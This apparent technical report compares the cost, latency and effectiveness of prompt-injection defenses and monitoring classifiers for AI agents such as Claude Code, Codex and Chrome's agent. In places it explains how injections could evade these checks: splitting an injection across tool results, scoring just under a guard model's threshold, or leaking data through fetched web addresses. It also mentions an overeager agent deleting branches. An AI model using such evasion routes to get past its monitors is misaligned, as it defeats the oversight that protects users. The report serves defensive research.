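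Replay checks normally have to run on the agent's own model, because a smaller model might choose a different action. CausalArmor can use a smaller model because that model only scores an action the agent has already written. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found that a model of about 12 billion parameters caught nearly all attacks, while smaller models missed more.

Scoring generates no output tokens, and the program can send all the prompts to a graphics processor in one batch. With s tool results, the batch contains 2 + s prompts: the full context, one without the user's request, and one without each result. At step 4 of the example task, that makes five prompts totaling about 21,500 tokens, more than the 19,000 input tokens the agent reads in the entire task. A small model can read them quickly, but the total grows steeply in long runs. After 50 tool results of the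 same size, one check would read about 2.4 million tokens, nearly twice as many as the agent had read in the run so far. Kim and colleagues say that their benchmarks had few tool results, and that a batch too large for the processor's memory can be split, which slows the check.

The conference slides for *Causal Armor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) put the overhead of scoring at 10% of one agent call, which would be about 0.2 seconds for one privileged action in the example task. The paper reports a much larger overhead for the whole defense. On benign tasks from DoomArena, a benchmark in which the agent serves customers of a simulated shop, runs with Gemini 3 Pro took 1.38 times as long with CausalArmor as without it. This figure is more useful for planning because it also includes repeated agent steps and the rewriting calls made after false alarms, and because a run may contain several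 privileged actions.

| Defense on DoomArena | Time, benign runs | Benign tasks completed | Time per completed task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73.6% | 1.0 | 88.9% |
| PIGuard | 1.16 | 55.1% | 1.55 | 5.6% |
| CausalArmor | 1.38 | 71.0% | 1.43 | 3.7% |

PIGuard took less time per attempt but more per completed task, because it blocked more legitimate text.

CausalArmor tests one tool result at a time. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker could therefore spread an injection over several results so that none of them dominates, though they think this is hard to do in ordinary language. Repeating the injection in two results might also work, because removing either copy leaves the other in place. They also advise operators to keep the scoring model secret, because an attacker who knows it can test attacks against it. If CausalArmor flags many steps, its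 overhead approaches that of rewriting everything.

### Running a check while the agent works

A program can run a check while the agent keeps working, and hold back only the actions that could do harm until the check finishes. The user then waits only if the check takes longer than the agent's work, and only for the difference.

A scan of a tool result can run while the agent's model reads the same text and writes its next step. In the example task, the larger Prompt Guard model takes 0.18 seconds to scan a result and the agent takes 2 seconds per step, so the scan adds no delay. If the scan finds an injection, the program discards the step and runs it again, which rarely happens in benign runs.

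Checks on proposed actions can run while the agent continues with later steps. Suppose the first three tool calls in the example task only read data and the fourth sends an email. A model that writes 200 tokens to judge each call takes 4 seconds per call, which adds 16 seconds to the run if the agent waits every time. If the program runs the reading calls without waiting and holds back only the email until all the judgments are in, the checks add 4 seconds.

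The same approach shortens slow checks. AttriGuard rewrites each tool result before it replays a step. Checking every call after the first this way adds about 48 seconds to the example task. If the operator wanted to check only the email, the program could start each rewrite as soon as the result arrived and run the rewrites in parallel. The last rewrite would finish 14 seconds after the agent proposed the email, and the 2-second replay would bring the delay to 16 seconds.

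Overlapping a check with the model's output works only if the program can stop in time. Anthropic's output classifier scores text as Claude writes it and ends the answer when the score gets too high. In the bug-bounty program that Sharma and colleagues ran on an early version, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a complete jailbreak. Tool calls are easier to hold back than streaming text, because a call does nothing until the program executes it.

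Calls that only read data are the weak point, because an agent that fetches a web address chosen by an attacker can put private data in the address itself. A check that finishes after the request is sent can't undo the leak, so the program should treat any tool that contacts an outside server as having side effects.

### The full stack, priced

The table shows what combinations of rewriting and replaying cost for the example task. The rewriting model and the agent are both Claude Opus 5.5 unless the row lists a different model. Times include only output generation, at 50 tokens per second, with all calls run in sequence.

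| Layers | Price | Multiplier | Price with caching | Multiplier | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.086 | 1.0 | $0.041 | 1.0 | 10 s |
| Rewriting every result | $0.168 | 1.95 | $0.122 | 3.0 | 74 s |
| Replaying three tool calls | $0.138 | 1.6 | $0.062 | 1.5 | 16 s |
| Both | $0.219 | 2.5 | $0.144 | 3.5 | 80 s |
| Both, with GPT-5.6 Luna rewriting | $0.142 | 1.7 | $0.067 | 1.6 | 80 s |
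| Rewriting 5% of results, replaying the last tool call | $0.111 | 1.3 | $0.061 | 1.5 | 15 s |

Rewriting fewer results reduces both cost and latency, while a cheaper rewriting model reduces cost but may not reduce latency. The last row is an average and excludes the guard model that picks the 5% to rewrite. That model would add less than a second.

Without caching, replaying only the last call costs 60% less than replaying all three. With caching, the saving is only about 25%, because the provider has to process all the altered tool results once whether the operator replays one call or all three. An operator who already benefits from caching could therefore replay every call for about half a cent more per task.

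Running the rewriting pass only on text that the guard model flags gives up some protection, because any injection the guard model misses reaches the agent word for word. With the benchmark's standard attacks and GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that 8% succeeded against the ProtectAI detector and none against the Sanitizer, so a cascade with that detector in front would let about 8% through. An attacker who knows the guard model can also write text that scores just below its threshold, so that the rewriting pass never runs.

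Replaying only the last call leaves the earlier ones unchecked. If an injection makes the agent open the wrong invoice at step 2, the replay at step 4 keeps that action and may well produce the same payment. Replays cover only tool calls, so neither stack replays the agent's final answer, where an injection could insert a false statement.

In the lighter stack, an injection that one layer misses is also less likely to be caught by another. If the guard model misses 10% of injections and rewriting misses 5%, as above, and we assume that a replay misses 10% and that the misses are independent, 0.5% of injections get past the full stack. The lighter stack lets through about 1.5% of those aimed at the last tool call and 14.5% of those aimed at an earlier one. Real figures are probably worse for both stacks, since wording that gets past one model often gets past another.

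The operator can use part of the saving to cover the largest gap. If the call at step 3 fetches a web address the agent chose, replaying that call too adds about $0.017 without caching and raises the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.5.

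## What deployed agents run, and how far cost explains it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described the defenses around their own agents. All three combine several layers, including a separate model or agent that reviews at least some of the agent's actions. They explain where each layer runs and often why, but they publish few figures for tokens or seconds. Many of the overhead figures below are therefore estimates for the example task.

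### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve most commands and file changes. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this mode as the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August. In recent versions, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*.

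Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context but still passes on the result. The second layer is a classifier that judges actions before they run. It first answers yes or no with a single token, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags in this first step.

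File reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Anthropic says it exempts the edits partly because of latency, and that users can review them later through version control. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests and the use of outside tools. Delegating work to another agent adds two checks, one of the task at the handover and one of that agent's full list of actions at the end.

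Anthropic describes the overhead without giving figures. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it mentioned a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency for tool calls." In August, it said each tool call used a small number of extra tokens. According to the documentation, each check also adds a network round trip before the action can run.

The overhead depends mostly on caching. The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty block rules, their exceptions and a step-by-step procedure. If it takes 5,000 tokens and all four tool calls in the example task need a check, the checks read 21,000 tokens, more than the agent reads in the whole task. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, they cost $0.084 without caching, nearly as much as the $0.086 for the task itself. If the rules are still cached from an earlier session, the checks cost about $0.006. Anthropic runs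 the classifier on one of its smaller Sonnet models, so the real cost is probably lower.

Anthropic tested both stages, the quick answer and the longer reasoning, on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The quick answer flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4%. At 50 tokens per second, 300 tokens of reasoning would take 6 seconds. Reasoning about every action would add 24 seconds to the example task, while reasoning about only 8.5% of actions would add 2 seconds on average. With the reasoning stage included, the checks cost about $0.009, or 21% of the $0.041 that the task costs with caching.

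The second stage reduced wrong blocks but let more dangerous actions through. In a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the quick answer alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

When a check wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, so the mistake adds a step but doesn't end the session. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

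In August, Anthropic stopped charging for the checks on its individual and Team plans and said it planned to do the same for companies that use Claude through the API or a cloud provider. According to the documentation, classifier calls still count toward token usage on Enterprise and API accounts. However, Anthropic has begun to run the checks on its servers as part of the agent's own model requests, so those sessions have no separate calls to count. Either way, the checks use the provider's compute, and an action can't run until it has been checked.

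### Approval by people as the baseline

Published multipliers compare defended agents with undefended ones, but many Claude Code users switched to auto mode from a mode that kept stopping to ask for approval. If a user takes 10 seconds to approve each of the four tool calls in the example task, the approvals add 40 seconds to the 10 seconds the agent spends writing. Auto mode's classifier instead adds about 2 seconds of reasoning and four short round trips, so the run takes roughly a quarter as long.

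Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people approve almost every permission prompt. Users accepted 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code.

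Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. That figure doesn't show how much time the classifier saves, because the users chose the mode themselves and may already have been more productive.

Much of the classifier's work has little to do with prompt injection. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager agents, such as one that deletes remote branches after a vague request to clean up. Trajectory Labs ran 720 injection attempts against each of several recent Claude models in Claude Code. None succeeded in auto mode, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards switched off. The attacks had been prepared against an older Claude model, so attacks written for the newer ones might succeed more often. In this test, though, the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all the protection and required no extra calls.

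### Codex and ChatGPT

Codex works inside a sandbox and requests approval when it needs to do something outside it. In the mode that OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes, a separate reviewer agent answers these requests instead of the user.

OpenAI says on its alignment blog that most actions run inside the sandbox without approval, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the rest. Sessions stop to wait for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. The sandbox therefore works like the lightweight first stage of a cascade, except that it uses no tokens. At a 99% approval rate, the operator runs about 100 reviews for each action stopped, and some of the stopped actions will be harmless.

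Those reviews still add up for some users. On OpenAI's community forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asked why the reviewer accounted for so many turns in a usage report and whether those turns counted against paid limits. This one complaint shows that a reviewer people rarely notice while working can stand out in a usage report, but it doesn't measure the overhead.

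ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the tools instead of adding a check. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so that no live request can carry private data to an attacker, and disables some features. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that most users don't need the mode. Rules like these take almost no compute, but users lose features. For example, they can't read a page that is missing from the cache.

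### Chrome

Chrome's agent, auto browse, uses Google's Gemini models to click and type on websites for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes its layers:

- The planning model reads web pages with spotlighting, and Google has trained it on known attacks.
- A classifier scans every page for injections while the planning model works on the same page.
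- A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action that the planning model proposes.
- A variant of the Critic judges whether a new website is relevant to the task, and ordinary code stops the agent from opening web addresses that aren't already public.
- The user has to confirm purchases, messages, sign-ins with saved passwords and visits to sensitive sites such as banks.

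The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the page. If it reads 600 tokens and writes 20 for each action, its four checks in the example task would cost about $0.011 at Opus 5.5's prices and take 1.6 seconds. The estimate for LlamaFirewall's longer alignment check was $0.055 and 16 seconds.

Parker says the input is short for security, because a page can't hijack a model that never reads it. Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping tool results away from its classifier, and found that including them along with the agent's own messages made the classifier less accurate. Both choices also cut the number of tokens.

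When the Critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which adds at least one more step. Google launched a simpler version of the website checks than it had designed, and it plans to tune them to reduce unnecessary friction for users.

Running the page scan in parallel with planning should save time, but Parker doesn't say whether Google chose the arrangement for that reason.

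### What the providers state

The table lists the overhead that each provider gives for its layers.

| Product and layer | Where it works | Stated overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, injection probe | Each tool result, before the agent reads it | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, action classifier | Actions that rules don't already allow | A small number of tokens and one round trip per check | Anthropic |
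| Codex, Auto-review | Requests to leave the sandbox | About 200 times fewer stops for a person than manual approval | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | All browsing and some tools | Cached pages only, some features disabled | OpenAI |
| Chrome, page classifier | Each page, in parallel with planning | Not stated | Parker |
| Chrome, User Alignment Critic | Each action, after planning | Not stated | Parker |
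| Chrome, user confirmations | Payments, messages, sign-ins | Not stated | Parker |

An operator could not calculate a multiplier from any of these entries. Later descriptions of Chrome are no more specific. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an article for companies that use Chrome, promises that the Critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" but gives no measurement.

### The price of a hosted scan

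Companies that build their own agents can buy scanning as a service. Groq, for example, charges $0.03 per million tokens for the smaller Prompt Guard model. The four tool results in the example task contain 3,200 tokens, so scanning them for a thousand tasks would cost about 10 cents, or 0.1% of the $86 the agent would cost. A service that charged ten times as much would add about 1%.

At the speeds Albrethsen and colleagues measured for the services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, four scans would add 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to the example task if the program sends all the windows of a result at once. That is 3% to 9% of the agent's writing time.

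The price of a scan is therefore a poor reason to leave it out, and the risk of wrong blocks is a better one. In the example task, a wrong block that forces an extra step costs about $0.019, as much as scanning 200 tasks.

Claude Code's probe avoids most of that expense by adding a warning instead of withholding the text. If the probe wrongly flags the third tool result and the warning takes 50 tokens, the agent reads those tokens twice, which costs $0.0004. But the injection stays in the context, so the agent's model and the classifier still have to resist it.

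### The designs that products leave out

McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security vendor Sophos, that no mainstream agent program has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design. He names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI as programs that use neither, and says no production-grade version of CaMeL exists.

Chrome comes closest to an exception. Parker says the dual-model design and CaMeL partly inspired its User Alignment Critic, a trusted model that never reads untrusted text. But the critic only approves or rejects actions. The model that plans them still reads web pages and doesn't write a program in advance. McKerchar's claim therefore holds for the complete designs, including at Google, whose DeepMind researchers developed CaMeL.

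Latency is one plausible explanation for which defenses deployed agents run. Ji and colleagues found that CaMeL took 3.5 times as long as the undefended agent in benign runs. Tallam and Miller estimate a wait of more than 10 seconds for ten emails, which they argue is often unacceptable in a customer-facing chatbot.

Token use explains Google's choice less well, since CaMeL used fewer tokens than the undefended agent in the same benign runs. The number of model calls doesn't explain it either. In the example task, CaMeL makes five calls without retries, while an agent with a Critic, the design Google chose, makes nine, although four of those are short checks.

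Compute cost explains less about the use of sandboxing, where the obstacles are setup work and lost functionality. A sandbox uses no tokens and almost no time, yet McKerchar reports that most agent programs leave it off by default. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation.

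### Other obstacles to the heavy designs

Of the 41 defenses that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 33 add computation, which gives a rough idea of how common these obstacles are. The table breaks that number down.

| Source of the added computation | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Calls to another large language model | 18 |
| A small trained model | 5 |
| Fine-tuning the agent's model | 4 |
| Probes that read the model's internal activity | 3 |
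| A code interpreter | 1 |
| Other | 2 |

The four defenses that rely on fine-tuning do their extra work before the agent runs, which leaves 29 that add work during a run. Even defenses that are easy to install usually add computation, so extra computation alone can't distinguish the designs companies adopt from those they ignore.

Wang and colleagues also grouped the defenses by how much of the agent a developer has to change. Seven need large changes to the agent's structure, eight change the structure of the prompt, and four replace the model. The other 22 are plug-ins that work outside the agent's loop. The counts cover defenses proposed in research papers found up to October 2025, so they don't show what companies installed.

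Plug-in defenses can be slow. Task Shield and MELON both leave the agent's loop unchanged, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, agents using them took 3.1 and 1.9 times as long as the undefended agent. Plug-ins are attractive because a company can add one to an existing product, measure the effect and remove it again, whereas adopting CaMeL would mean replacing the loop.

The heavy designs also complete fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, and Ji and colleagues measured 60%, compared with 80% for the undefended agent. Some of that loss comes from what Wang and colleagues call context-dependent tasks, in which the right action depends on something the agent reads during the task. They found that 34 of the 41 defenses can't handle such tasks by themselves, because they accept only the user's request as a source of instructions.

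Coding agents routinely need to read a tool's result before choosing the next step. They run a test, read the error and decide what to change, or follow the setup steps in a project's documentation. A planner that never reads tool results would have to foresee each error before the first test ran. Browsing has the same problem, as Foerster and colleagues found when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI are coding tools, so their makers would have a reason to avoid CaMeL even if it took no extra time.

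Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. Claude Code depends on rules too, but Anthropic writes the default set, so customers can start without writing their own. An organization that uses its own servers and storage still has to list them, or the classifier will treat them as external and block some legitimate work.

A company deciding against CaMeL today would probably weigh all of these obstacles, and none of the providers says which mattered most. Failed tasks and rebuilding seem to explain the decision better than token use does. Latency matters too, but the same companies accept much longer delays when an agent waits for a person.

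### Where providers mention cost

The table separates the choices that providers link to tokens or latency from those where the link is an inference.

| Choice | Reason the provider gives | Link to tokens or latency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier skips edits inside the project | Latency, and users can review edits later | Stated |
| It reasons only about flagged actions | Saves reasoning tokens | Stated |
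| It doesn't read tool results | Keeps injections out of the classifier | Inferred |
| Claude Code replaces approvals with a classifier | Approval fatigue, better blocking, longer uninterrupted work | Stated for the user's time |
| Chrome's Critic reads only metadata | Keeps web pages from influencing it | Inferred |
| Chrome scans pages in parallel with planning | None | Inferred |
| Lockdown Mode is optional | Most users don't need it | Inferred |

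Where companies link their defenses to latency, tokens or compute, these affect how they run a layer they had already decided to have, including which actions the classifier skips and when it reasons. No provider in the table says it rejected a whole type of defense because of tokens or seconds.

### Waiting users and background jobs

A user watching an agent work notices added seconds. A half-hour delay may not matter for an overnight job, but a single approval request can stop the job until morning.

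Rewriting every tool result could be practical for an overnight job, but it is far too slow when someone is waiting at a screen. In a hundred-step run, the agent receives 99 results, and rewriting them at 16 seconds each adds about 26 minutes. If GPT-5.6 Luna does the rewriting, it adds about $0.12 to a run that costs $1.57 with caching, or 7%.

The layers that Anthropic and Google describe don't include a rewriting pass, even for long jobs. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode, with the same probe and classifier that a developer gets when working interactively. If latency were the main obstacle to heavier defenses, background agents would be the most likely to have them. Providers may prefer to maintain one design for both interactive and background work. Rewriting can also interfere with coding agents, however much time they have,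 because they need a file's exact text to edit it.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. McKerchar estimates that each approval takes seconds to minutes, and warns that people approve without reading when a system asks too often.

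In recent versions of Claude Code, non-interactive runs start in the mode that requires approval unless the developer chooses another. Nobody is there to approve calls during the run, so the program denies any call that needs approval and doesn't already have it. Developers can approve calls in advance with rules, which add no overhead per run. If a rule is missing, the agent has to find another way or leave part of the job undone, so denied actions can hurt these jobs more than the latency of any check.

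### Low-value and high-value actions

Providers put few resources into checking actions that users can easily reverse and reserve human review for those they can't. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarizes guidance by security specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organization. For reasons of control rather than cost, the specialists advise sending every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

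Tallam and Miller propose a similar scheme for CaMeL. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check of where the data came from. A change within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted. Sending an email or transferring money would need the full rule checks and approval with multi-factor authentication.

A simple comparison shows when a check is worth its price. If q is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the check stops, and L is the loss from one of them, the check saves more than it costs when

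q · d · L > c

where c is the cost of checking one action. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful. By the estimate above, Claude Code's classifier costs about $0.002 per check, and it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It pays for itself if a harmful action would cost more than about $240.

Suppose a person spends 10 seconds on each approval and their time costs $60 an hour, or $0.17 per approval. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, approvals pay for themselves only if a harmful action would cost more than about $123,000. A careful reviewer who stops 90% lowers that threshold to about $18,500. Both thresholds depend heavily on q, which attackers can raise by targeting a particular agent, but the ratio between the classifier's threshold and the reviewer's does not depend on q.

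By this measure, it makes sense to ask a person only about rare actions that could do serious damage. In line with this, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code starts in manual mode by default for organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

Chrome's agent tries to stop and ask before a $50 purchase, even though that amount is far below the point where a confirmation is worth the user's time. Spending the user's money probably requires their consent whatever the expected loss. Most browsing tasks include few such requests, so the confirmations add little waiting.
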